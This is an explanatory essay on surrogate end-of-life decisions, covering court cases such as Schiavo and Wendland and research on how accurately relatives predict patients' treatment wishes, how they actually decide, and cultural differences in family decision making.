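Doctors removed the tube in October 2003. Six days later Florida's legislature passed a law written for her case that let Governor Jeb Bush order them to put it back. The state's Supreme Court struck the law down in 2004 because it let the governor override a final court judgment. After doctors removed the tube again in March 2005, Congress passed an act allowing her parents to bring their claims in federal court. Her parents argued that the Constitution required clear and convincing evidence. The federal appeals court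 answered that Florida already had this standard and that its courts had applied it. Go Syfert's *In Re Guardianship of Browning* quotes the passage. The federal judges refused to order feeding to resume, and she died on March 31, 2005. Neither law changed how much proof a judge needed or produced new evidence of her wishes.

### When the patient is conscious

Robert Wendland was in his early forties when his truck overturned in California in 1993. He was in a coma for more than a year and came out of it with severe brain damage. He could follow some simple commands, such as to catch a ball, but he could not speak or swallow. In 1995, after his feeding tube had come out several times, his wife, Rose, decided not to let doctors replace it. His daughter and brother supported her, but his mother went to court to stop her.

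Wendland's family recalled two conversations from shortly before the crash, one when Rose's father was dying on life support and one when Wendland's brother warned him about drinking and driving. Wendland had said that he would not want to live if he could not do basic things such as feed himself and talk, which is close to his later condition. But the California Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that Rose needed clear and convincing evidence either that he would have refused treatment or that stopping it was in his best interests, and that she had proved neither. It found his remarks too general because he had not been talking about life in a conscious but severely damaged state. Wendland had died of pneumonia a few weeks before the ruling.

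The court limited this rule to conscious patients. A state appeal court had already let a guardian remove the feeding tube of a man in a vegetative state, provided the guardian acted in good faith, on medical advice and in the man's best interests. The judges thought that *W*, the harm of wrongly stopping treatment, was higher for someone like Wendland, who still had experiences to lose. That seems right, but consciousness can also raise *C*, the harm of wrongly continuing it. A conscious patient who would have refused treatment can suffer from it, whereas Cruzan probably could not. When a therapist questioned Wendland using a yes-and-no board, he answered several questions but gave no answer when asked whether he wanted to die. Consciousness justifies a higher threshold only if it raises *W* by a larger proportion than *C*.

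### What can a casual remark prove?

Judges have reason to be wary of a patient's remembered remarks. LSU Law Center's *The U.S. Supreme Court's Ruling* points out that accepting them conflicts with the usual rules for wills, since states generally don't let witnesses' memories of what a dead person said settle that person's intentions. The *Cruzan* majority found it odd to require a written document for inheriting property but accept a remembered conversation as grounds for letting someone die.

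But few people leave better evidence of their wishes. Surveys that the justices cited found that between 9% and 23% of Americans had put treatment instructions in writing, while 56% had told relatives whether they would want life support in an irreversible coma. A dissenting judge in the O'Connor case wrote that a patient who tells her family she does not want machines to keep her alive is using the only terms she knows. If courts insist that she name the treatment and the diagnosis, they will exclude nearly everyone who has not spoken to a lawyer.

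How much a remark proves depends on what a judge would have believed without it. Brennan cited a 1988 Colorado poll in which 85% of respondents would not want artificial feeding if they became permanently unconscious. If a patient like Cruzan has an 85% chance of being someone who would refuse, and such people are twice as likely as others to say they would not want to live as a vegetable, her remark doubles the odds of refusal from 85:15 to 170:15. That raises the probability to about 92%. If only 40% of people would refuse a tube in the bookkeeper's condition, awake and possibly improving, the same kind of remark raises the probability from 40% to about 57%. Neither the factor of two nor the 40% comes from research, but they show how similar remarks could justify stopping treatment for Cruzan and not for the bookkeeper.

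On these numbers, most of the confidence about Cruzan's wishes comes from other people's preferences, not from anything she said. With a threshold of 75%, the poll alone would justify stopping treatment for a permanently unconscious patient who had never mentioned the subject. The *Quinlan* judges came close to this reasoning when they appealed to what most people would choose. Courts in Missouri and New York rejected it because they required evidence of the patient's own expressed intent. A patient there who would very likely have refused treatment could still receive it for decades.

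Additional witnesses strengthen the case only to the extent that their memories are independent. If three relatives have discussed a remark for years before the trial, their agreement proves less than a matching account from a co-worker who has never met them. A memory may also become more definite once the family has settled on a decision, even if no one is lying.

### When nobody knows

If a patient never said anything useful about her wishes, a court that requires clear and convincing evidence of refusal will keep her on treatment. The burden of proof then acts as a default, and for these patients it matters more than the exact standard. If only their own statements counted, the evidence would fall short whether the court required 60% certainty or 90%.

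Missouri's legislature had provided that failing to sign a living will created no presumption about what a person wanted, but the state court's rule had much the same effect as a presumption in favor of treatment. Brennan also questioned the majority's description of continued feeding as the "status quo". Doctors had put in Cruzan's feeding tube, with her then husband's consent, while they still hoped she would recover. If the state had not intervened, her family's decision to stop feeding her would have taken effect.

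Defaults also apply when no judge is involved. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* describes continued intervention as medicine's usual response to uncertainty, and notes that surrogates who cannot bear to choose often default to it by asking doctors to do everything. New Jersey's rule in *Quinlan* sets a different default: the family's sincere judgment stands unless the doctors or the ethics committee disagree about the prognosis. This rule suits patients whose relatives know them well and agree with one another, but it would not have helped a judge choose between Michael Schiavo and the Schindlers.

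A default in favor of treatment can even lead to deaths. Brennan warned that families and doctors may decide not to start a treatment if they expect it to be very hard to stop. Some patients would then miss a chance of recovery because of a rule meant to protect them from dying too soon.

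## How accurately do relatives predict what patients want?

The judges who decided what Nancy Cruzan and Terri Schiavo would have wanted could not check whether they were right. Researchers can test relatives' predictions by asking patients who still have capacity what they would want in a hypothetical illness, and comparing their answers with what their relatives predicted. Surrogate accuracy is the share of predictions that match the patient's stated choice.

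### About two-thirds right

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict what patients want. The studies included 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time, with a 95% credible interval of 63 to 72% (under the researchers' statistical model, the true average has a 95% probability of being in this range). They were most accurate, at 79%, in scenarios about the patient's current health, and least accurate, at 58%, in scenarios involving dementia or stroke. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin.

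The bookkeeper's stroke is therefore the kind of case in which relatives did worst, and naming her son in a directive would probably not have made him a better judge of her wishes. Her doctors would probably not have done better, though. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, note that relatives may still predict patients' preferences more accurately than physicians do. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that accuracy is a weak justification for relying on relatives, and they called for research into whether the practice benefits patients and families in other ways.

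Later research has produced similar averages. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles and found a median accuracy of 71%, with about half of the results between 64% and 75%. This does not mean that relatives have improved since 2006, because the median gave every percentage equal weight, so a study of 14 pairs counted as much as one of 2,750 couples. Some of the studies also date from the 1990s, and some asked about other things, such as whether the patient would accept residential care. Results varied widely, and surrogates in Dening and colleagues' study of 60 pairs averaged only 39%.

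Swiss studies of older couples show that measured accuracy depends on what people are asked and how their answers are scored. *Awareness of Partner Preferences for End-of-Life Aspects and Treatments* (Vilpert, Meier and colleagues, 2022) reports 44% accuracy on eleven aspects of dying, such as being free of pain or not being alone, and 62% on three medical treatments. The 2025 study, by several of the same researchers, used data from 667 people aged 50 or over. Each question about the eleven aspects had four possible answers, from "very important" to "not important", and people matched their partner's exact answer on an average of 5.1 aspects, or 46%. When the same answers were scored only on whether people knew if something was important to their partner, the average rose to 8.6, or 78%.

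More than 80% of these people said they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well, and their confidence had some basis. Those who said they knew their partner's treatment wishes very well got about half a question more right, out of three, than those who said they knew them poorly. Still, depending on the question, up to 42% of the people who thought they knew their partner's wishes were wrong. Doctors can therefore learn a little from a partner's confidence, but they still need to ask what it is based on.

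### Comparing relatives with a guess

Relatives generally predict patients' wishes better than chance. On a yes-or-no question, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and both the pooled average of 68% and the bottom of its credible interval are well above that. The statement by Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, that surrogates are "no more reliable than chance" is therefore wrong as a general statement, although they also cite research that puts the error rate between one-third and one-half.

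*Substituted judgement* (1999) studied 20 patients with AIDS, heart failure or liver disease at a veterans' hospital in Puerto Rico. The researchers concluded that neither relatives nor physicians predicted patients' wishes better than chance, because a statistic called kappa was below 0.4. Kappa measures how far two people's agreement exceeds what chance would produce, given how often each of them chooses each answer. It is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, so a kappa of 0.3 is weak agreement but still better than chance. Twenty patients are also too few to settle the question. If relatives were really right 68% of the time, a sample of that size could easily give a result between about 50% and almost 90%.

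But beating a coin is not much of an achievement if most patients want the same thing. Suppose that 70 out of 100 patients would refuse a treatment. A stranger who always guesses "refuse" scores 70%, two points more than the average relative. Now suppose that the 100 relatives also predict "refuse" 70 times, and are right in 68 cases. Their predictions must then divide as follows:

| | Relative predicts "refuse" | Relative predicts "accept" |
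|---|---|---|
| Patient would refuse (70) | 54 | 16 |
| Patient would accept (30) | 16 | 14 |

If the relatives had handed out their 70 refusals and 30 acceptances at random, they would have matched the patients in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. They actually beat this by 10 points out of a possible 42, so

kappa = (0.68 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.24.

The stranger's kappa is zero, despite the higher score, because always giving the same answer requires no knowledge of any particular patient. The relatives do have some knowledge, since they recognize 14 of the 30 patients who want treatment, all of whom the stranger misses.

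Whether this makes the relatives more useful depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If wrongly withholding treatment is as bad as wrongly giving it, the stranger does slightly better, with 30 mistakes to the relatives' 32. If wrongly withholding it is three times as bad, the stranger's mistakes add up to 90 units of harm (30 × 3) and the relatives' to 64 (16 × 3, plus 16). Giving everyone the treatment would cause 70 units of harm. Accuracy percentages don't reflect this difference because they count all mistakes equally.

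In *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) asked 401 outpatients aged 65 or over about four treatments in nine imagined illnesses. The surrogates the patients had chosen predicted their answers no more accurately than a method that always gave the most common answer. When Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002) tested this method over time, it again did at least as well as relatives.

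One question in the Swiss data was whether people would want to forgo all life-prolonging measures if an accident, stroke or heart attack left them without capacity and doctors thought they were unlikely to regain it. Partners predicted the answer correctly 81.3% of the time, their best result on any question. But 94.6% of respondents wanted to forgo the measures, so guessing that everyone did would have been more accurate. Some partners said they had no idea, and excluding them raises the partners' accuracy to about 91%, which is still below 94.6%.

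How much patients agree with each other may also explain part of the difference between scenarios in the 2006 review. If nearly everyone who is fairly healthy wants treatment, a relative can accurately predict what a patient would want in her current health without knowing her views. In Smucker's study, surrogates were 99% accurate on one current-health scenario. Opinions about life after a stroke probably differ more, so a relative needs to know the particular person.

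Accuracy scores also don't show whether relatives would overtreat or undertreat the patient. The relatives in the Puerto Rican study tended to withhold life support that the patient wanted, while the physicians tended to provide life support that the patient didn't want. The researchers noted that other studies had found the reverse, and suggested religious, cultural and economic differences as possible reasons. Clayton and colleagues also cite work by Schmid in which too little advance care planning predicted undertreatment errors among Black surrogates and overtreatment errors among White ones. A hospital that assumed all families err in the same direction, and corrected for it, would make matters worse for some of them.

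### The patient's own answers set a limit

Even someone who knew a patient perfectly would not score 100%, because patients do not always give the same answer twice, as the studies of stability showed. Suppose again that each patient has a settled preference, from which her answer on any given day departs with probability *e*. Suppose too that these errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. She repeats her answer if both answers are right or both are wrong, so if she repeats it 80% of the time,

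(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.8.

Expanding and dividing by two gives *e*² − *e* + 0.1 = 0, and the solution below one half is *e* ≈ 0.11. A relative who knew the patient's settled preference perfectly would therefore match her stated answer about 89% of the time. That upper limit would be about 82% if the patient gave the same answer when asked again only 70% of the time, and about 95% if she did so 90% of the time.

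With an 89% ceiling, a score of 68% is less poor than it looks, but the allowance is modest. Let *q* be the probability that the relative correctly predicts the settled preference. His prediction matches the stated answer if both reflect that preference or if both depart from it, so

0.89*q* + 0.11(1 − *q*) = 0.68,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.73. Broström suggested that relatives might be better at predicting a patient's considered decision than her answer to a questionnaire. On these assumptions they are, by about five points. More than a quarter of their predictions would still be wrong.

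The calculation fails if patients are really changing their minds. A patient who refused treatment in spring and wants it by autumn may have stated her wishes correctly both times. In that case she has no settled preference for her son to discover, and he would be wrong in autumn if he relied on what she said in spring, even if he remembered it perfectly.

### Projection

Relatives who misjudge a patient's wishes often seem to be projecting, which means predicting that someone else wants what they want themselves. Fagerlin (2001), in *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, drew on social psychology research suggesting that surrogates' own preferences may influence their predictions. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses’ End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007) found projection in a long-running Wisconsin survey. Husbands and wives misreported their spouse's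 preferences 13% of the time in a scenario about cognitive impairment and 26% of the time in one about physical pain. The pattern was similar for men and women, whether or not they were the spouse's legal proxy.

Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, looked only at wrong predictions about seriously ill hospital patients. In 144 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogate had wrongly predicted whether the patient wanted resuscitation, and 62.5% of these errors matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient. In 294 pairs, the surrogate was wrong about whether the patient would put living longer ahead of relief from pain, and 88.4% of those errors matched the surrogate's own wishes for the patient. With only two options, many matches could occur by chance, so the first result is much weaker evidence than the second. What surrogates want for a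 patient may also differ from what they would want for themselves. A woman might refuse a ventilator for herself but hope her husband would accept one, because she does not want to lose him.

A relative who always projects their own wishes onto the patient is right exactly as often as the two agree. If 70% of people would refuse a treatment and relatives were no more alike than strangers, projecting would be right 58% of the time, the same as the random matching above. A daughter would be right about her mother 70% of the time if she would refuse the treatment herself, but only 30% of the time if she would accept it. Relatives, however, often share a religion, an upbringing and years of conversation. If a couple agreed on 80% of treatment questions, projecting would be right 80% of the time, more often than the stranger's guess.

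A relative can reasonably project his own views onto the patient when he has good reason to think the patient shares them on the matter at hand and he has no better evidence of what the patient wants. The bookkeeper's son might ask whether he and his mother usually felt the same way about illness and dependence. If she nursed her husband cheerfully for years and her son would have found that unbearable, his horror of a feeding tube is poor evidence that she would feel the same. Projection is least accurate for patients who differ most from their families, so they most need a surrogate who sets his own views aside.

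Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, found signs of projection. They also found that relatives may not follow their own predictions when they decide for a patient, which accuracy scores miss. They asked 153 people in relationships to imagine a burdensome treatment, without which the patient would die and which might leave the patient bedbound or unaware if it failed. Participants said whether they would accept it as the chance of success fell in steps from 90% to 10%. On average, the point at which they predicted their partner would stop accepting the treatment was within two percentage points of their own. When they decided for their partner, however, they accepted odds about seven points worse than they would accept for themselves, and about five points worse than they thought their partner would accept.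 The researchers did not ask the partners, so the study cannot show whether the predictions were right.

### Does talking about it help?

The evidence that discussing a patient's wishes helps relatives predict them is surprisingly weak. Such discussions should help if relatives rely on their own preferences only because they lack better information. But Shalowitz and colleagues, Smucker and colleagues, and the Wisconsin study all found no gain in accuracy from earlier discussions. Vilpert and colleagues, however, found higher scores among people whose partners had discussed their wishes with them, completed a directive or named them as proxy. Clayton and colleagues also cite a 1998 study of 300 pairs, led by Sulmasy, in which the odds of a correct prediction were nearly twice as high if the patient had discussed end-of-life care with the surrogate in detail.

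Couples who talk may differ from couples who don't, for instance by being closer or having more similar views to begin with. What they talk about may also matter. Many surveys would count "Don't ever let them keep me going on machines" as a discussion, but the bookkeeper's son still had a lot to work out after hearing it.

A randomized experiment can separate the effect of discussing wishes from differences between the pairs who discuss them and those who don't. Matheis-Kraft and Roberto ran one in 1997 with 60 older women and their proxies. Clayton and colleagues list it among the studies in which planning improved accuracy, and write that proxies did better after listening to the woman discuss her values, but the results were much less favorable. The proxies made thirty predictions, covering ten situations in each of three mental states. In 27 of the thirty, agreement was not significantly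 higher in the group that had heard the discussion. The percentage of agreement was higher in that group in only 11. With thirty comparisons at the usual 5% level, researchers should expect one or two to look significant even if the discussion had no effect. The experiment was small enough to miss a modest benefit, but it does not establish one. Peter Ditto's larger trial tested written directives as well as discussion.

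Describing the illness better might help more than discussing values. In a trial led by Volandes, 14 surrogates predicted which of three types of care their patients would choose if they had advanced dementia. All of those who watched a video of a patient with the disease predicted correctly, compared with 33% of those who heard only a verbal description. But the video may have taught the surrogates nothing about the patients they represented. If it made almost everyone choose comfort care, patients and surrogates would agree for that reason alone. That could still be an improvement if the choice was better informed.

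### Unsure answers and imagined illnesses

How researchers count unsure answers can substantially change an accuracy score. Clayton and colleagues list two analyses led by Moorman, each covering 2,750 couples and using the same set of case descriptions. In the 2008 analysis, spouses were wrong in 12 to 22% of cases and unsure in another 11 to 16%, which leaves 62 to 77% correct. The 2009 analysis reports 74% and 87% correct. Leaving out the unsure answers raises 62% to 74% (62 / (62 + 22)) and 77% to 87% (77 / (77 + 12)), so the spouses may have predicted equally well in both analyses.

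Neither way of counting is obviously correct. A husband who says he doesn't know has not made a wrong prediction, and in a hospital he might find someone who knows more. But he has not supplied the patient's wishes either, and leaving him out makes surrogates as a group look better informed than they are. When the patient herself is unsure, her relative has no right answer to give, but leaving those pairs out removes some of the hardest cases.

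The hypothetical scenarios also make it hard to know how well real surrogates predict. A healthy woman filling in a questionnaire has no symptoms and only a few lines of description to go on, and nobody will act on her answer. Her husband can't question a doctor or spend days at the bedside thinking it over. Real surrogates can do both, but they may be exhausted and frightened, so they could predict better or worse than they do in experiments. Some experimental scores may also be too high because couples helped each other with their answers, which Meier and colleagues acknowledge could have happened with their paper questionnaire.

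Researchers can't settle how accurate surrogates are by checking real decisions, because the patients who could confirm or correct them have lost capacity. Some patients die after the surrogate refuses life support, so they can never be asked. A few recover and can say what they would have wanted, but they are not typical, and those who are glad to be alive may approve of treatment they would have refused.

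Studies of people with some cognitive impairment come closer to the situations in which surrogates actually decide, but their results are harder to interpret. In research led by Chau, surrogates correctly predicted 79.5% of unimpaired older people's preferences about residential care, but only 62.5% of impaired people's. The surrogates may have known the impaired group less well, or the impaired people may have given less consistent answers, so that even a perfectly informed surrogate would have matched fewer of them.

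## How do relatives actually decide, and is it what patients want?

In the accuracy experiments, relatives only had to predict a patient's choice. A daughter making a real decision for her mother may be trying to do something else, such as spare her mother pain or keep her brothers from quarrelling. Whether she is wrong to do this depends partly on what her mother wanted from her.

### What surrogates say matters most

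Devnani, Slaven and colleagues (2017), in *How Surrogates Decide*, surveyed 362 people in Indiana who had made decisions for hospital patients aged 65 or over. Two-thirds were the patient's children. Each rated sixteen principles, from the patient's pain to the cost of care, and picked the most important one. The researchers expected most people to choose a principle about the patient's preferences, but only 21.1% did, while 77.8% chose one about the patient's well-being. The most common choice was the patient's pain and suffering, at 21%. Another 12% chose what the patient would have wanted, judging by past wishes, slightly fewer than chose "trying everything possible" to save the patient.

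Some of these surrogates may have turned to best interests, as the usual order of standards allows, because they knew too little about the patient's wishes. But 67.4% of those who put well-being first had talked with the patient about health care wishes, so complete ignorance can explain at most a third of these cases. The talks may not have covered the decision they faced. The categories also overlap. If a woman had asked above all not to suffer, her son might have picked "pain and suffering" out of respect for her wishes, and the researchers would have counted him as putting well-being first. Surrogates also cared about principles they ranked lower. On average they rated six principles "extremely important", and 54.7% gave that rating to the patient's past wishes.

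Vig and colleagues (2006) interviewed fifty people who expected to make medical decisions for chronically ill American veterans. The participants planned to rely on past conversations, documents, an "inner sense" that came from shared experience, their own values, or help from other people. Devnani and colleagues note that 36% planned to use more than one of these.

*Cross-sectional survey of surrogate decision-making in Japanese medical practice* found that only 1.8% of 1,000 surrogates had relied on a single ground. The table sorts the main grounds in the Indiana and Japanese surveys. The Indiana column counts only the highest of four ratings and the Japanese column counts the highest two, so figures can be compared within a column but not across columns.

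| Ground | Indiana: "extremely important" | Japan: important |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's wishes | 55% (past wishes) | 62% (presumed wishes) |
| Patient's way of life | Not on the list | 87% |
| Patient's pain | 67% | 91% |
| Hope | 46% ("trying everything possible") | 89% (chance of recovery) |
| Surrogate's own preference | No figure, but almost nobody put it first | 89% |
| Family's needs | No figure, but almost nobody put them first | 50% (burden of long-term care) |
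| Patient's religion | 29% | 13% |

The Japanese surrogates more often considered how the patient had lived than what the patient would have chosen. This resembles proposals to replace substituted judgment with a judgment about the patient's life as a whole, but few of these surrogates had much other evidence, and nearly half said the patient had never expressed any wishes about medical care. Many also considered their own preferences, especially eldest sons, of whom 91.7% considered what they themselves wanted and 60.2% considered what the patient would have wanted.

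These results don't establish that American surrogates are less self-interested, because the two groups were surveyed under different conditions. A research assistant interviewed the Indiana surrogates, many while the patient was still in the hospital, and few people in that position would say their own wishes had mattered most. The Japanese surrogates answered online at least four months later.

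### Watching families decide

The sociologist Susan Shapiro watched surrogates instead of relying on their descriptions of themselves. For *Speaking for the Dying* (2019), she and a medical social worker spent more than two years in two intensive care units at a large teaching hospital in Illinois. They observed over 1,000 encounters about 205 patients, according to the American Bar Foundation's *ABF Scholar Sheds a Light on Life-and-Death Decisions in Intensive Care* (2019), which reprints her first chapter.

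The chapter describes two families at opposite extremes. In one, a 76-year-old man had documented that he did not want a breathing tube, but he agreed to one at 3:25 one morning, when he was alone and struggling to breathe. By six o'clock ten furious relatives were at his bedside. His daughter-in-law said he had told her his wishes in detail within the last three months, and that the tube went against them. His wife thought he had agreed only because he was frightened. After consulting the chair of the ethics committee, the doctors removed life support at 10:30, and he died around midnight.

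His family gave the kind of reason that substituted judgment requires, but they used it to override the last thing he had said. If he still had capacity at 3:25, his consent was a change of mind and should have counted. If fear and lack of air had taken away his capacity, his family's knowledge of him was better evidence of his wishes. The attending physician saw the difficulty and told the family that people in distress sometimes decide differently.

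The other patient was a 55-year-old man whose brain had died after an aneurysm burst. His relatives asked for more tests, read the scan report themselves, and still refused to accept that he was dead. His sister said, "People come back." Some of them told the chaplain that God would decide. They brought in a lawyer and eventually found another hospital to take him, and a death notice appeared a few days later. In Shapiro's account, the relatives argued about miracles and better surgeons, and Shapiro quotes nobody on what the man would have wanted.

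Most families were less single-minded. Some repeated the patient's instructions, some tried to decide as the patient would, and some aimed at the patient's welfare. Others waited in the hope that the patient would recover enough to decide, left the outcome to God, or followed their own interests. A few never actively decided, because they denied how ill the patient was or distrusted the doctors. Many moved from one approach to another during a single stay. Shapiro found that patients were more likely to receive aggressive treatment when their surrogates opted out of deciding than when their surrogates repeated their wishes.

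She and her colleague wrote down the conversations from memory after each meeting, so the dialogue is a reconstruction. This makes her evidence weaker on the exact reasons people gave than on who wanted what.

Relatives speak more freely about their own motives in interviews. Tanaka, Ohnishi and colleagues (2021), in *Grounds for surrogate decision-making in Japanese clinical practice*, analyzed interviews with 14 people who had decided about life-sustaining treatment for an older relative. One family tried to work out what the father would have chosen after hearing what the doctor said, which closely matches the definition of substituted judgment. Another surrogate knew that the patient had refused life support but wanted them to live anyway. Others considered whether they could manage care at home, or tried to balance the patient's intentions against the family's lives.

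When relatives talk about religion or hope, it can be hard to classify because they may be expressing the patient's own beliefs. *Documentation of best interest by intensivists* (Ratnapalan, Cooper and colleagues, 2010) describes a review of twelve disputes before the Ontario board that rules on consent to treatment. The relatives often invoked God or religion and stressed their own values over the patient's. But in an Ontario court case, a family successfully appealed against the board's decision to withhold life support, partly because the mother used to say "where there's life there is hope". The court treated that as her own belief, which the law required her surrogates to consider. A doctor who hears a relative talk about hope therefore needs to ask whether the patient felt the same way.

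### Meaning to follow a partner's wishes

Surrogates can intend to do what the patient wants and still decide differently. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* tested this with 12 couples in and around Nottingham, England, who had been together for an average of 41 years. The task resembled the one in Batteux and colleagues' earlier experiment. Depending on the scenario, a failed treatment would leave the patient dead, bedbound or unaware. This time participants also explained their choices in an interview.

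People deciding for their partner accepted odds about nine percentage points worse than they accepted for themselves, excluding one couple with unusually specific views about their health. Yet in interviews, the vast majority said they had tried to choose what their partner would want, although the researchers had never mentioned that standard. Their decisions differed more from their partner's own answers when failure meant living with a disability than when it meant death.

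These people may not have been fooling themselves. Suppose a husband thinks there is a 60% chance that his wife would refuse the treatment, and he considers letting her die against her wishes three times as bad as treating her against them. By the same arithmetic that applied to the courts, he should refuse only if he is at least 75% sure that she would, so he accepts the treatment. He is still trying to respect her wishes, but he is allowing for the chance that he has misjudged them. He may also just want her to live. The participants did talk about giving their partner a better chance of living, and an experiment that records only decisions can't separate that motive from caution about a mistake.

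### What doctors contribute

Shapiro saw physicians frame the decision for surrogates and sometimes persuade families to consider it on different grounds. Physicians could therefore steer surrogates toward the patient's wishes, but many themselves seem to rely on the patient's best interests. Devnani and colleagues cite a survey of physicians who thought the patient's preferences were the right standard. Only a third of them said those preferences had mattered most in their actual decisions.

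Medical charts contain little about patients' views. Ratnapalan and colleagues read 260 notes about conversations with the families of 105 patients who died in a Toronto intensive care unit in 2006. The typical note was 51 words long. Doctors recorded options for future life support for 88% of patients and an estimate of survival for 50%. For 18% of patients, they recorded what the patient would think of intensive care that led to a loss of function, and for 2%, what the patient would think of care that led to a long stay in an institution. They almost never recorded their own forecasts of quality of life or of the need for long-term care.

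These figures probably understate what doctors said, since half of the patients died within two days and busy doctors may discuss more than they write down. Some evidence for this comes from White and colleagues, who recorded end-of-life discussions between intensive care doctors and families. Ratnapalan and colleagues report that the recordings contained significantly more statements about how well the patient would function than about whether the patient would survive. The two studies took place in different hospitals, though, so the doctors may also have behaved differently.

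In the Japanese survey, 63.7% of surrogates remembered the doctor asking about the patient's earlier preferences, and 78% remembered the doctor giving an opinion about what was best. More than a quarter had at most one family meeting. Surrogates were more likely to report considering the patient's presumed wishes when nurses, social workers or other staff took part. This could be because these staff ask about the patient's life, or because hospitals that involve them also do other things well.

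Doctors also supply the prognosis, and families may not interpret it as the doctors intend. Around nine in ten of the Japanese surrogates said they had understood what would happen without treatment. But a family can understand a prognosis without believing it, as the brain-dead man's relatives did when they said they accepted what the doctor told them but needed to be sure. Zier, Sottile and White (2012) gave surrogates short prognoses and found that they interpreted favorable ones roughly as stated but grim ones as more hopeful than they were.

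A surrogate who misunderstands the prognosis can choose wrongly even if he knows exactly what the patient would want. If a mother would accept a ventilator at a 20% chance of survival but not at 5%, a son who is told 5% but believes 20% will choose a ventilator she would have refused. In a study of 323 American nursing home residents that Ratnapalan and colleagues cite, surrogates who understood the expected complications of advanced dementia had about a third the odds of choosing burdensome treatment in the last three months of life. The study was observational, so those surrogates may have differed in other ways, but a doctor can at least teach a family about the illness in an afternoon.

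### What deciding does to the surrogate

In 2011 David Wendler and Annette Rid reviewed 40 studies covering 2,854 surrogates. The quantitative studies found that at least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally from making treatment decisions, often for months and sometimes for years. They reported stress, guilt and doubt about whether they had decided correctly. A few also felt some satisfaction at having supported the patient. Many said that knowing what the patient wanted made the decision easier to bear.

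Later evidence on that last point is less encouraging. The Indiana surrogates who put the patient's preferences first were no less anxious, depressed or conflicted than those who put well-being first, though distress was low in both groups, which makes a difference hard to detect. Shapiro found that the surrogates who tried hardest to follow the patient's wishes tended to be the most distressed. Surrogates may be relieved to know what the patient wanted and still find it dreadful to carry out, especially if it means letting the patient die.

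Some surrogates prefer to share responsibility for the decision with the doctor, including 45% in the Indiana study. In *Families' Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making*, 43.3% of 60 Japanese family members wanted to decide jointly and equally with the physician, and only one wanted to decide entirely alone.

### How much freedom patients give

Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway the patient's surrogate and doctor should have to override that answer if doing so would be better for the patient. Of the 150, 39% would give no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway. A surrogate who always followed the stated wish would be doing what the 39% asked, but would be stricter than many of the others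 wanted.

Puchalski and colleagues (2000) found even more willingness to let others decide. They used two large American studies, one of hospital patients aged 80 or over and one of seriously ill adults. Patients said whether they would want doctors to follow their own stated preference about resuscitation if they lost capacity, or to let their family and physician decide. About 71% of the older patients and 78% of the seriously ill ones chose family and physician.

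The question made patients choose between two things that can go together, so the result doesn't show that three-quarters of them gave up their wishes. A man may pick his wife and doctor because he trusts them to do what he told them. Sehgal's question is better evidence because it asked specifically about overriding the patient's answer, on the condition that the override was good for the patient. Someone who grants complete leeway on those terms hasn't agreed that her son may keep her alive because he can't face losing her.

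Still, some patients want their families' interests to count. In *Ethical Aspects of the Relationship Between Clinicians and Surrogate Decision Makers* (2007), the ethics committee of the US veterans' health system reminds clinicians that patients may want surrogates to consider other people affected by the decision, and even the surrogates' finances. It adds that many patients want doctors to follow the surrogate's decision because they want the surrogate to be the one who decides.

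Surrogates may give their own burdens less weight than patients would like. In *Factors underlying surrogate medical decision-making in middle eastern and east Asian women*, women ranked 28 considerations from the position of a patient and of a surrogate. They gave more weight to the burden on the family and the surrogate when they answered as patients, and more weight to the fear of loss when they answered as surrogates. In both roles, they ranked the patient's health above the patient's preference. A mother with these priorities might want her daughter to consider her own job and children, while the daughter thinks that would be selfish.

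Members of the public also allow surrogates to depart from written instructions, although this is easier to approve of when the patient is hypothetical. CU Anschutz's *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia* (2024) summarizes a national American survey by Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues. Respondents were more likely to say that a surrogate should choose comfort care if the patient had dementia, even when the patient's directive asked for life-extending treatment. This finding is as much a reason for caution about giving surrogates leeway as a reason to allow it, because respondents were applying their own view of life with dementia to someone who had put the opposite view in writing.

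People care about who decides as well as what is decided. Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014) asked people to imagine being a patient or a surrogate and to rate procedures for making the decision. Both groups were most satisfied when the patient had named the surrogate, and less satisfied when the law assigned one or when several relatives decided together. In a second study, with 64 real families, the procedures differed little in how accurately they predicted the patient's wishes. If patients still prefer to name a surrogate, they must have some reason besides better predictions.

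### Where the family is expected to decide

Most of the American surrogates in these studies were white women. American law starts from the patient's right to choose. By contrast, Japanese guidelines treat relatives as people who can help presume the patient's wishes, and recommend that the family and medical team decide together through repeated discussion. The Japan Geriatrics Society's guidelines also recommend considering the family's circumstances.

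Custom affects both what patients know and who speaks for them. Tanaka and colleagues write that telling patients about their likely decline is taboo in Japan, and that seniority often determines who becomes the surrogate. A patient who was never told what to expect had little chance to form an informed wish about it, and a surrogate chosen by seniority may be poorly placed to guess what she would have wanted if she had known.

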